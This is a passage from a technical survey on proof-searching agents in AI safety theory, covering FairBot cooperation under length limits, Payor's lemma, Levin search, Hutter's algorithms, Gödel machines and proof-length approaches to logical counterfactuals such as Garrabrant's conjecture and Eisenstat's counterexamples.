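Nobody has calculated the threshold for k in any standard system. The proof by Duclaux and colleagues shows that a threshold exists without giving its value, because one step uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a proof exists but gives no bound on its length. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak system and recording the smallest k at which two given agents cooperate. Any change to the rules, the abbreviations or the encoding of programs could move the threshold.

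The copies cooperate for all large k in every formalism that meets Critch's conditions, regardless of the programming language or the order of the search, though the order can greatly affect the running time. Critch and colleagues' sample code tries strings drawn from a 100-character alphabet in alphabetical order, so finding a 1,000-character proof could take about 10^2000 attempts. If the search tried the right proof first, both programs would stop in a fraction of a second.

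The condition on numerals is needed because FairBot_k's source code could otherwise write k as a row of k successor signs. Every sentence that quoted the code would then have more than k symbols, so no proof about FairBot_k would fit within the agent's length limit. FairBot_k would defect against everyone, however large k was.

The choice of formalism matters more for some other pairs of programs. CupodBot, the mirror image of FairBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch and his co-authors conjectured that FairBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. They could not use the symmetry between the two programs to prove this, because a proof system need not treat the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" alike.

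Duclaux and colleagues designed a system that treats the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" alike. Its extra axiom states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the symbols turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches succeed or fail together, and the programs take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. This settles the conjecture for every k, but only in this system. If a system writes "cooperate" as 0 and "defect" as S0, exchanging them can change the length of a proof, so the argument fails.

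### Proving that a search fails

FairBot has more trouble with opponents that cooperate only because a proof search fails. One such program looks for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. It will cooperate with FairBot_k, since FairBot is not CupodBot. But FairBot_k will cooperate only if it can prove that this search fails, and the search would succeed if the proof system were inconsistent. Duclaux and colleagues show that if FairBot_k finds such a proof, then S has a proof, only slightly longer than k symbols, that no proof in S of up to nearly k symbols leads to a contradiction.

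Whether S can do this is an open question. Even for theories with finitely many axioms, where Pudlák's upper bound on the length of such consistency proofs is a constant times k, the answer depends on the constant. Constant factors tend to change between deductive systems, so FairBot_k might cooperate with this opponent in one system and defect in another, however large k is.

The same question arises for PrudentBot, which is designed to exploit programs that always cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot meets both conditions, but it defects against DefectBot because its proof search fails. PA cannot prove that an unlimited search of this kind fails, since that would prove PA's own consistency, so PrudentBot's designers let it use PA + Con(PA) for the second check. In the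 length-limited version that Duclaux and colleagues study, PrudentBot uses S for both checks. It cooperates with FairBot if S has short enough consistency proofs, and otherwise both defect.

### Opponents that use different formalisms

Critch's theorem assumes that both agents search for proofs in the same system, but it extends to some pairs that use different systems. Suppose one FairBot_k uses a Hilbert system, the other uses the sequent calculus for the same theory, and translating a proof at most squares its length. Take f(k) = √k. Any Hilbert proof of mutual cooperation with at most √k symbols has a translation of at most k symbols, so both agents would find a proof and cooperate. Since √k grows faster than any power of log k, the theorem applies, and the two agents cooperate for all large k. With the earlier figures and e(n) = 10n, the guaranteed threshold rises from 193,000 to about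 170 billion.

If one agent accepts only cut-free proofs, translating a proof into that form can lengthen it by a tower of exponentials. The limit f(k) would then have to grow more slowly than log k, so the theorem would no longer give any guarantee.

Agents that use different theories can also cooperate, as long as the theories have enough arithmetic in common. Suppose one FairBot_k uses PA and the other uses ZFC. PA can describe a search through ZFC's proofs without assuming ZFC's axioms, and it can verify that a PA proof of mutual cooperation can be translated into a ZFC proof that is not much longer. A short enough PA proof would therefore lead both agents to cooperate, and Löb's theorem for PA provides one.

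### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a simpler route to cooperation, which doesn't need the self-referential sentence Ψ. Write □A for "A has a proof in S" of any length. *Payor's lemma* is:

if S ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then S ⊢ x

The proof starts from the fact that if x is true, then so is □x → x, whether or not □x is true. A proof of x therefore extends to a proof of □x → x, so S proves □x → □(□x → x). Combined with the assumption, this gives □x → x. Since S proves □x → x, it also proves □(□x → x), and the assumption then gives x.

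In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) takes x to be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Then □x → x means that the group is "trustworthy", and the lemma's assumption is that its members cooperate once they have verified this. An earlier post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, describes the approach based on Payor's Lemma as roughly three times more efficient than the one using Löb's theorem, measured by proof length and complexity.

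With limits on length, the difference can be much larger. Suppose each agent cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, of "if x has a proof of at most j symbols, then x", where j is slightly less than k. The first part of Payor's argument proves this sentence in a number of symbols proportional to log k, and the agents cooperate once k is large enough for that proof to fit. The function e(n) doesn't affect this threshold, because no agent has to prove that a proof exists. If the proof takes 1,000 × log₂ k symbols, as in the earlier example, the threshold is about 13,750.

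However, this design may be less safe than FairBot. Against DefectBot, x is false, so the sentence the agent tries to prove amounts to "x has no proof of at most j symbols". Without length limits, S cannot prove this, by Gödel's second theorem. With limits, S can prove it by showing that no proof of about j symbols leads to a contradiction. If j is much smaller than k, the agent will find such a proof and cooperate with DefectBot. If j is only slightly smaller than k, whether it cooperates depends on the same open question about short consistency proofs.

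The wiki page *Payor's Lemma* says the lemma may also have a version for agents that reason with probabilities, where Löb's theorem fails.

### Levin search

A search for programs has a similar dependence on the reference machine. Leonid Levin's universal search applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs in parallel, gives each program p a fraction 2^(−length(p)) of the computing time, and stops when one of them produces a correct solution. As Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains, this takes at most

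2^(length(p)) × (the running time of p, including the check)

for every program p that solves the problem. In this sense Levin search is as fast as the best program, up to a factor that does not depend on the problem instance. But the factor does depend on the reference machine, and a compiler constant of c bits can multiply it by 2^c, on top of any slowdown from interpreting one machine's programs on another.

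Suppose that a fast factoring program takes a million steps and is 20 bits long on machine U but 50 bits long on machine V. At a billion steps per second, Levin search on U finds the factors within 18 minutes. On V, the search would need about 36,000 years to finish running the same program. If V also has a 30-bit factoring program that takes a billion steps, the search would finish that one first, after about 34 years. Changing the machine therefore changes both which program solves the problem and how long the search takes. By comparison, a compiler constant of 30 bits raises the limit on a forecaster's total squared error by only about 21.

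Choosing a machine on which the best program is one bit long also reduces the factor to 2. The machine's designer would already have to know that program, just as the designer of U_bad had to know the string s.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search has to check every proposed solution, which is impossible for many problems. Hutter's algorithm M checks programs instead. Its user supplies a program or formal specification p* for some function, and M looks for faster programs that provably compute the same function. It divides its time among three tasks:

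- 10% goes to listing proofs, to find programs that provably match p* and have a provable limit t_p on their running time;
- 10% goes to calculating these time limits for the current input x;
- 80% goes to running whichever program has the lowest time limit so far.

For every program p with such a proof, the running time of M is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (the time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

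where d_p and c_p don't depend on x. For instance, nobody knows whether some program can multiply two n × n matrices in about n² log n steps. If one can, and if both its correctness and its speed have proofs, then M already multiplies large matrices at most about five times more slowly.

The large factor in Levin search remains in d_p and c_p. The reference machine determines d_p, which is 40 × 2^(length(p) + length(t_p)), where length(t_p) is the length of a program that calculates the time limit. The theory and the deductive system determine c_p, which is at least of the order of 2^L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest suitable proof. If L is 1,000, c_p is more than 10^302 steps. If another deductive system doubles the length of the proof, c_p roughly squares. Even polynomially equivalent systems can give very different values of c_p, because a translation that squares the length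 of the proof would raise c_p to more than 10^301,000.

Hutter also measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that provably computes the same function as p*. He shows that some program is both nearly this short and as fast as M, apart from different constants. Changing the machine changes the measure by at most a compiler constant, but adding an axiom can change it by any amount. For example, suppose p* prints a stored string of a million random bits if its input is a PA proof of 0 = 1, and 0 otherwise. PA + Con(PA) proves that p* always prints 0, so the measure is tiny with proofs in PA + Con(PA). PA cannot prove this, and any program that PA proves equivalent to p* must contain nearly a million bits, because one could recover the stored string from it by searching PA's proofs.

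### AIXItl

AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. It considers every program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps to choose an action. Each program must also output an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl uses only programs with a proof, below a fixed length, that this estimate is never too high. For each action, it follows the program with the highest estimate. Hutter describes AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits, and gives its computation time as of the order of t × 2^l.

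The comparison therefore covers only policies with short enough programs and short enough proofs. A policy that takes l bits on one machine may take l + 30 bits on another, and raising the limit to include it multiplies the computation per step by about a billion. Changing the deductive system can also make a good policy's proof too long. AIXItl measures expected reward with AIXI's universal prior, so on a machine with a dogmatic prior it may, like AIXI, rate obeying the prescribed policy as best.

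### The Gödel machine

The proof search is fixed in both of Hutter's designs. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof search. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a utility function, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what its designers know about the environment. It rewrites its code only after proving that doing so now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Since leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function.

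The initial search runs short programs that write proofs, instead of trying all proofs in order of length. A very long but repetitive proof can have a short program, so this search may find it quickly. This also reduces how much the choice of deductive system matters. Suppose a proof has 10,000 bits in one system and a million bits when translated into another, and a 300-bit program writes the first version. If a 2,000-bit program translates proofs from the first system into the second, then a program of about 2,300 bits writes the second version. Listing proofs in order of length would take about 2^1,000,000 attempts in the second system, while the search through programs takes about 2^2300 times as long as writing and checking the proof. The remaining constant depends on the programming language used for the proof-writing programs, as in Levin search.

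A Gödel machine can replace its proof search with a faster one if it can prove that this is worthwhile. But Schmidhuber acknowledges that it must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, for example because its axioms are too weak. Two machines with the same hardware and goals can therefore rewrite themselves differently if their axioms differ.

### Stronger theories and trust

Gödel's speed-up is a reason to give these agents more powerful axioms. Suppose an opponent searches all proofs in S of at most 10^100 symbols for a contradiction, and cooperates if it finds none. By Pudlák's bounds, proving in S that it cooperates may take about 10^95 symbols. A proof in S + Con(S) should need at most a few thousand, so a FairBot with a limit of a million symbols would cooperate if it used S + Con(S) but not if it used S. In Hutter's algorithm, a new axiom that shortens a proof by 100 bits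 makes c_p about 10^30 times smaller.

The new axiom helps only if the agent can rely on it. For an opponent that always halts, the theory only needs to contain PA and be consistent. PA can prove what the opponent does by tracing its run, so a theory that also proved the opposite would be inconsistent. Even the false axiom ¬Con(PA) would do no harm here, because PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent.

The same axiom could ruin a Gödel machine with an unlimited lifetime. If the environment gives an enormous reward for finding a contradiction in PA, the machine can use ¬Con(PA) to prove that rewriting itself to do nothing but search for one will eventually bring the reward. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, it may adopt the rewrite and search forever.

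Consistency is also hard to confirm by searching for contradictions. Suppose a FairBot uses PA + ¬Con_PA(10^100), an inconsistent theory whose contradictions are too long to find. Its opponent cooperates only if it finds a contradiction in PA of at most 10^100 symbols. The opponent will defect, but FairBot will quickly prove in its theory that the opponent cooperates, and so will cooperate.

By Löb's theorem, S cannot prove in general that whatever S proves is true, so a Gödel machine that starts with S has no general argument in S for relying on the theorems of S + Con(S). Its designers can add Con(S) to the initial axioms if they are confident that S is consistent, but the machine will then be unable to prove that S + Con(S) is consistent.

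## Counterfactuals defined by the shortest proof

An agent can also search for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take action a, I get payoff u" and take the action with the highest payoff. But once a theory proves that the agent won't take a, it proves every such sentence about a, whatever the payoff.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose that an agent can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars. Write A for the agent's action and U for its payoff, each of which is the output of a program whose code the agent has. PA proves "if A = five, then U = 5" and "if A = ten, then U = 10" from the code of U alone, so one would expect the agent to take the ten. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, explains how Löb's theorem can make it take the five. Reasoning in PA, suppose that PA proves A = five:

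1. Then PA proves that A is not ten, so it also proves "if A = ten, then U = 0".
2. If the agent tries a payoff of 0 for the ten before it tries 10, it records 0.
3. It records 5 for the five, compares 5 with 0 and takes the five.

PA therefore proves "if PA proves A = five, then A = five". By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = five. What PA proves is true, so the agent takes the five. The sentence "if A = ten, then U = 0" is a *spurious counterfactual*, which is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten.

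The second step works only if PA can tell in which order the agent searches. In Benson-Tilsen's model, an oracle tells the agent whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first that PA can prove. Its choice then depends only on the true payoffs and on the first payoff it tries for each action:

| First payoff tried for the five | First payoff tried for the ten | Action |
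|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | ten |
| 5 | 0 | five |
| −1 | 0 | ten |

In the last row the agent makes the right choice for a bad reason. PA proves that the agent won't take the five, so the agent records a payoff of −1 for the five.

The oracle covers proofs of every length, so changing the deductive system has no effect in this model. An agent without an oracle has to act on the proofs it finds first, and the rules, axioms and search procedure determine which it finds first.

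### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov's *chicken rule* adds one instruction at the start of the agent's program: if PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action immediately. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives a short proof that this works. Suppose PA proved "if A = ten, then U = 0". It also proves "if A = ten, then U = 10", so it would prove that A is not ten. The agent would then take the ten, which would make that theorem false. Since PA is sound, the only payoff it can prove for the ten is 10. By the same argument, the only payoff it can prove for the five is 5, so the agent takes the ten.

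In *updateless decision theory* (UDT), an agent asks what would follow if its algorithm always produced a certain policy. *Modal UDT*, a version based on provability, goes through the payoffs from best to worst and, for each payoff u, through the actions. It takes the first action a for which PA proves "if A = a, then U = u", and takes a default action if it finds none. It doesn't need a separate chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent does not take the ten, it would also prove that if the agent takes the ten, it gets the best possible payoff, and the agent would act on this in the first round of its search.

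Benson-Tilsen proved that, in this model, the only search orders that guarantee the best payoff are those that start, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. Starting this way has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

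### Garrabrant's conjecture

Another way to identify spurious counterfactuals is by proof length. In the comments on Slepnev's post, a reader suggested dismissing "if P, then Q" as silly if a disproof of P or a proof of Q is shorter than the shortest proof of the conditional. The reply was that adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others could defeat this test.

Scott Garrabrant proposed a related conjecture at a MIRI workshop in May 2015:

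if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ

Most participants thought at first that this couldn't be right. After many failed attempts to refute it, they started calling it the "Trolljecture".

For example, suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the five after a long calculation. Reading the code of U might give a 200-symbol proof of "if A = ten, then U = 10". Proving "if A = ten, then U ≠ 10" requires refuting "A = ten" by tracing the calculation, which might take 10,000 symbols. The first proof is shorter, so the conjecture implies that the agent would have received 10 dollars if it had taken the ten, which is the intuitive answer.

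Garrabrant deliberately left three expressions undefined. "Legitimate counterfactual consequence" refers to an intuition that nobody can yet define. "Much shorter" could provisionally mean half as long. Garrabrant left the deductive system and theory for "the shortest proof" unspecified to rule out counterexamples in which PA has no proof of φ → ¬ψ, but we reject ψ because a stronger theory has a very short one.

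For any particular formalism, we can easily change what the conjecture implies by adding an axiom. Because the agent takes the five, "If A = ten, then U = 0" is already a theorem, so adding it as an axiom yields no new theorems. But "If A = ten, then U ≠ 10" then has a proof of perhaps 60 symbols, less than a third of the length of the proof of "If A = ten, then U = 10". The conjecture now implies that taking the ten would not have paid 10 dollars.

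A different set of rules could have the same effect, because switching between polynomially equivalent systems can change which of two proofs is shorter. If translation can square a proof's length, the verdict is guaranteed to hold only if the longer proof originally has at least 6.4 billion symbols.

A stronger theory can also narrow the gap between the proof lengths. Suppose the agent takes the 10 dollars only if it finds a proof of a contradiction in PA with at most 10^100 symbols. As in the earlier FairBot example, adding Con(PA) shortens the proof that this search fails from about 10^95 symbols to a few thousand. The proof for 10 dollars is still shorter, but by a factor of about ten instead of more than 10^92.

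Garrabrant considered a definition of "much shorter" that would have removed part of this dependence. Under this definition, the conjecture is true if, for some computable function f, it holds whenever φ → ψ has a proof of length n and φ → ¬ψ has none of length f(n) or less. If two formalisms have the same theorems, some computable function limits how much longer proofs become in translation. So if the conjecture is true in one formalism for some f, it is true in the other for a larger f. But its defenders could always choose a larger f, so no single pair of sentences could refute it. Garrabrant rejected the definition for that reason.

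### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses two short programs that refer to each other:

- A takes action 1 if PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 10", and otherwise takes action 2.
- U pays 5 for action 2. For action 1, it pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if PA is inconsistent.

PA is consistent, so action 1 would intuitively have paid 10. But PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 0". A slightly simplified version of Eisenstat's proof, carried out in PA, starts by supposing that A = 1:

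1. According to A's code, the search must have succeeded, so PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 10".
2. PA can check that the search succeeded, so it also proves A = 1, and therefore U = 10.
3. U pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so U = 0.

PA can't prove "if A = 1, then U ≠ 0", because it can't prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, the search would succeed, A would take action 1 and U would be 0. "If A = 1, then U = 0" does have a proof, so it meets any definition of "much shorter". The conjecture implies that if the agent had taken action 1, U would have been 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

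Eisenstat also gives a version in which both proofs exist. In this version, A searches only proofs of at most n symbols. The argument above still works, and since n appears in it only as a numeral, its length grows in proportion to log n. PA can now also prove "if A = 1, then U = 10" by running the whole search and concluding that A is not 1. But this proof must have more than n symbols, because otherwise A would have found it and taken action 1. If the short proof has 1,000 × log₂ n symbols and n is 10^100, the lengths are about 330,000 and more than 10^100. Squaring the first and taking the square root of the second still leaves them about 39 orders of magnitude apart, so switching between the usual deductive systems doesn't change which proof is shorter.

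A stronger theory does reverse the result. PA + Con(PA) proves "if A = 1, then U = 10" in a few lines from the code of U. This looks like the kind of case Garrabrant wanted to exclude, since a short proof in a stronger theory supports our intuition about the right answer. But if both programs refer to PA + Con(PA) instead of PA, the same problem arises in that theory, and one needs an even stronger theory.

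Eisenstat locates the mistake in the first step of the proof, which infers from the agent's action that its search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this step reasons from effect to cause. The inference is logically valid but a poor way to evaluate a counterfactual. If we turn a barometer's needle to "storm" by hand, we don't expect a storm, even though the needle normally points there because one is coming.

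Benja Fallenstein found a similar problem with modal UDT. Suppose that action 2 pays 5, and that action 1 pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it pays 0. PA doesn't prove this, so intuitively action 1 would pay 10. But PA can prove, using Löb's theorem, that modal UDT would take action 1 only if PA also proved that it wouldn't. The agent therefore expects action 1 to pay 0, and takes action 2. Demski's *Troll Bridge* gives a later example, in which crossing a bridge pays 10 unless PA is inconsistent. Its type of agent avoids spurious counterfactuals in the five-and-ten problem, but still doesn't cross the bridge, because of Löb's theorem.

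### Distances from contradictory premises

Patrick LaVictoire developed a new version of the conjecture with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. In *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, LaVictoire starts from a set of axioms S that includes the counterfactual assumption, so S may be inconsistent. The *distance* d_S(φ) is the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, and the *valuation* of φ is

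ν_S(φ) = d_S(¬φ) / (d_S(¬φ) + d_S(φ))

A contradictory S proves both φ and ¬φ, but the valuation of φ is close to 1 if φ has a much shorter proof than ¬φ. If S is consistent, theorems have a valuation of 1 and refutable sentences 0.

This gives the intuitive answer to Eisenstat's example if S consists of PA, Con(PA) and A = 1. U = 10 follows in a few lines from the code of U, but a proof of U ≠ 10 has to go through Gödel's second theorem. If the two proofs have 200 and 200,000 symbols, the valuation of U = 10 is 0.999. The new conjecture is that, for agents and universes defined in terms of provability, the correct counterfactuals are those with high valuations in a sufficiently strong theory. PA alone isn't strong enough here, because PA and A = 1 give U = 10 a valuation of 0.

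Extra axioms can still change the answer. A commenter pointed out that mathematicians adopt useful theorems as new starting points, and that the contradiction is much easier to find if Gödel's theorem is one of them. If that axiom shortens the proof of U ≠ 10 to 2,000 symbols, the valuation of U = 10 falls to 0.91. PA + Con(PA) also proves A ≠ 1. If A ≠ 1 is added as an axiom, S contradicts itself immediately, and U ≠ 10 might follow in 100 symbols. The valuation of U = 10 is then 0.33, although the set of theorems has not changed.

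How much new rules can change the valuation depends on how much translation between the old and new rules can lengthen a proof. If translation in either direction lengthens a proof at most tenfold, the original distances of 200 and 200,000 can come no closer than 2,000 and 20,000, and the valuation of U = 10 stays above 0.9. If translation can square the length, the valuation could fall to about 0.01.

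LaVictoire shows that valuations behave approximately like probabilities under one condition. Let N be the length of the shortest contradiction from S, and suppose that φ, ψ or the negation of one of them has a proof of length n, where n is much smaller than N. Then

ν_S(φ and ψ) + ν_S(φ and not ψ) = ν_S(φ) + an error of the order of n/N

With n = 200 and N = 200,000, n/N is 0.001. If a new axiom reduces N to 600, n/N rises to 1/3 and the formula gives very little information. Without a short proof, the sum can be wrong even when φ and ψ are closely related. LaVictoire describes a case in which ν_S(φ) should be about 0.67, but the two terms on the left add up to at least 0.79.

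The valuations also never reach 0 or 1 when S is inconsistent. If the shortest contradiction takes N steps, they lie between 1/(N+2) and (N+1)/(N+2). With a three-step contradiction, every sentence has a valuation between 0.2 and 0.8. LaVictoire thinks this may be a virtue, since a mathematician can say something about a world in which Fermat's Last Theorem is false but hardly anything about one in which 1 + 1 = 3. But mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently in naive set theory before Bertrand Russell found a short contradiction in it, and the valuation can't account for that.

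### A second counterexample

Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a stronger version of the new conjecture, which adds to PA the principle that everything PA proves is true. Let X be a statement such that neither X nor its negation has a proof of fewer than L symbols in this stronger theory. X might say, for instance, that some extremely distant digit of π is even. Then define:

- A takes action a if PA has a proof of fewer than L symbols of "if A = a, then U = 10", and otherwise takes action b.
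- U pays 5 for action b. For action a, it pays 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false.

The agent takes action b, but assume A = a. A's code then implies that PA has a proof of "if A = a, then U = 10". What PA proves is true, so U = 10. This proof is very short whether X is true or false. A proof of U = 0 would also establish that X is false, so it presumably needs about L symbols. U = 10 therefore has a high valuation even if X is false and action a would have given U = 0.

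The result looks even stranger if we exchange the two payoffs for action a, so that it pays 10 if the digit is odd. By the same reasoning, the digit would then have been odd if the agent had taken action a. In both cases, if the agent had taken action a, the digit would have had whichever parity earned the prize.

Changing the deductive system doesn't help, because we can make L as large as we like while barely lengthening the short proof. If X is false, adding its negation as an axiom gives U = 0 a short proof too, but then neither answer has a clearly shorter proof.

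LaVictoire added a note to the post saying that this version of the conjecture also fails. One commenter continued to defend it. An agent has to reason from its own action to some mathematical facts to recognise that a related program will make the same choice, as in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. The commenter considered replacing every copy of the agent's code in the universe with the chosen action, but this misses programs with different code that depend on the same mathematical fact. This is a problem for anyone who wants to forbid backward reasoning altogether, but it doesn't make the verdict about π more plausible.

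### Counterfactual induction

Alex Appel's *counterfactual induction* combines proof length with logical induction. When an ordinary logical inductor prices a refutable sentence near zero, a conditional probability given that sentence is a ratio of two tiny numbers, which traders can shift at very little cost. Appel instead gives each sentence φ a value in the imaginary world where a set of assumptions A is true. The first attempt at a definition was

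V_A(φ) = (length of the shortest contradiction from A and φ) / (length of the shortest contradiction from A alone)

If A leads to a contradiction after 10,000 symbols, and A and φ together lead to one after 500, φ has a value of 500/10,000 = 0.05. But if φ is unrelated to A, both φ and ¬φ can have a value of about 1, although the values of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1.

Appel therefore kept a modified version of the ratio only as an upper limit, and added four conditions:

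- sentences that are equivalent by propositional logic, given A, have the same value;
- the values of φ and ¬φ add up to 1;
- A has a value of 1;
- the value of "φ or ψ" is at most the sum of the values of φ and ψ.

Appel could not prove that all the conditions are compatible. Even if they are, the values need not be probabilities. Suppose that exactly one of four events must happen, and that every group of one, two or three of them has a value of 1/2. The values of the four groups of three then add up to 2, but their probabilities would have to add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of the groups.

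The upper limits depend on the formalism much as LaVictoire's valuations do. In the five-and-ten problem, let A be the assumption that the agent takes the ten, and suppose that A leads to a contradiction after 10,000 symbols. Adding "U = 0" might reduce this to 500, because U is coded to return 10 when the agent takes the ten, so the value of "U = 0" is at most about 0.05. Adding the theorem "if the agent takes the ten, then U = 0" as an axiom reverses the answer. A alone then leads to a contradiction after about 550 symbols, and the limit for "U = 0" rises to about 0.9. "U = 10" contradicts the new axiom in perhaps 100 symbols, so its value is at most about 0.18.

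The rules matter too, because Appel's definition requires that if φ leads to a contradiction in L symbols and ψ leads to one in L′, then "φ or ψ" leads to one in at most L + L′. An ordinary deductive system takes a few more symbols to combine the two arguments, so one has to adjust its measure of length.

This method also fails on Eisenstat's first example. PA is consistent with A = 1, but adding U = 10 leads to a contradiction, so the value of U = 10 is 0. In the stronger theory PA + Con(PA), A = 1 is itself contradictory, and U = 10 can then have a high value.

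### Proposition graphs

Donald Hobson tried to remove the dependence on a particular formalism by considering many formalisms at once. In a *proposition graph*, each sentence is a point, and a line connects two sentences if a single rule turns one into the other. For example, one rule exchanges "p and q" with "q and p", and another removes a double negation. A proof is a path that starts at the sentence "true". Hobson sketches a way to turn any formal system with checkable proofs into such a graph.

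Two formalisms count as equivalent if each can be translated into the other, symbol by symbol, so that two sentences have a path between them exactly when their translations do. Hobson illustrates this with two notations for the integers. The first has the symbols a for +1 and b for −1, and a rule that deletes ab or ba. The second has f, g and h, with these rules:

- delete fffgg;
- exchange f with hg;
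- exchange fh with hf, and gh with hg.

In the second notation, f amounts to +2, g to −3 and h to +5. One can translate a as ffg and b as fg, so the two notations are equivalent. But deleting ab takes one step in the first notation, while deleting its translation takes four:

ffgfg → ffghgg → ffhggg → fffgg → nothing

Hobson hoped to base counterfactuals on something like proof length, averaged over all equivalent formalisms with more weight on simpler ones. Adding a theorem as an axiom shortens some proofs but makes nothing new provable, so the enlarged formalism is already part of the average. The same is true of changing the rules, if a suitable translation exists. But adding Con(PA) to PA increases its power by making new sentences provable, so mapping each sentence to itself no longer counts as a translation.

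The average still requires weights, and weighting formalisms by simplicity requires choosing a language to describe them. Averaging over reference machines failed to solve this same problem. Hobson also stopped before defining a counterfactual. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* tries to continue the project, but its author got stuck before fully defining one and could only hope to prove that the result would not depend on the remaining choices.

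### Causes and effects among mathematical facts

Averaging over equivalent formalisms would not resolve Eisenstat's first counterexample. PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 0" and does not prove the opposite, so the same is true of every formalism with PA's theorems, whatever its rules or abbreviations. If the difference in length between two proofs is large enough, a change of notation cannot reverse which is shorter. Here the difference is infinite, because the opposite has no proof, and so the shortest-proof definition gives the wrong answer in all of these formalisms.

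In a causal model, we cut an event off from its causes before asking what it would lead to. This requires knowing which facts are causes and which are effects, and nobody has a satisfactory way of ordering mathematical facts like this. The simplest ordering puts the agent's action first and everything else after it. It works wherever modal UDT does, but it treats everything that provably follows from the action as an effect of it, including the inconsistency of PA.

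Another proposal treats proof length as a kind of time. A theorem whose shortest proof has length k becomes known at time k, and facts can influence only later facts. This would block some backward reasoning, but the order of facts would again depend on the formalism. One participant in the discussion thought that delaying every statement of the form a + b = c by one step would probably work just as well. Eisenstat doubted that any objective order exists, and thought it absurd that there could be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122.
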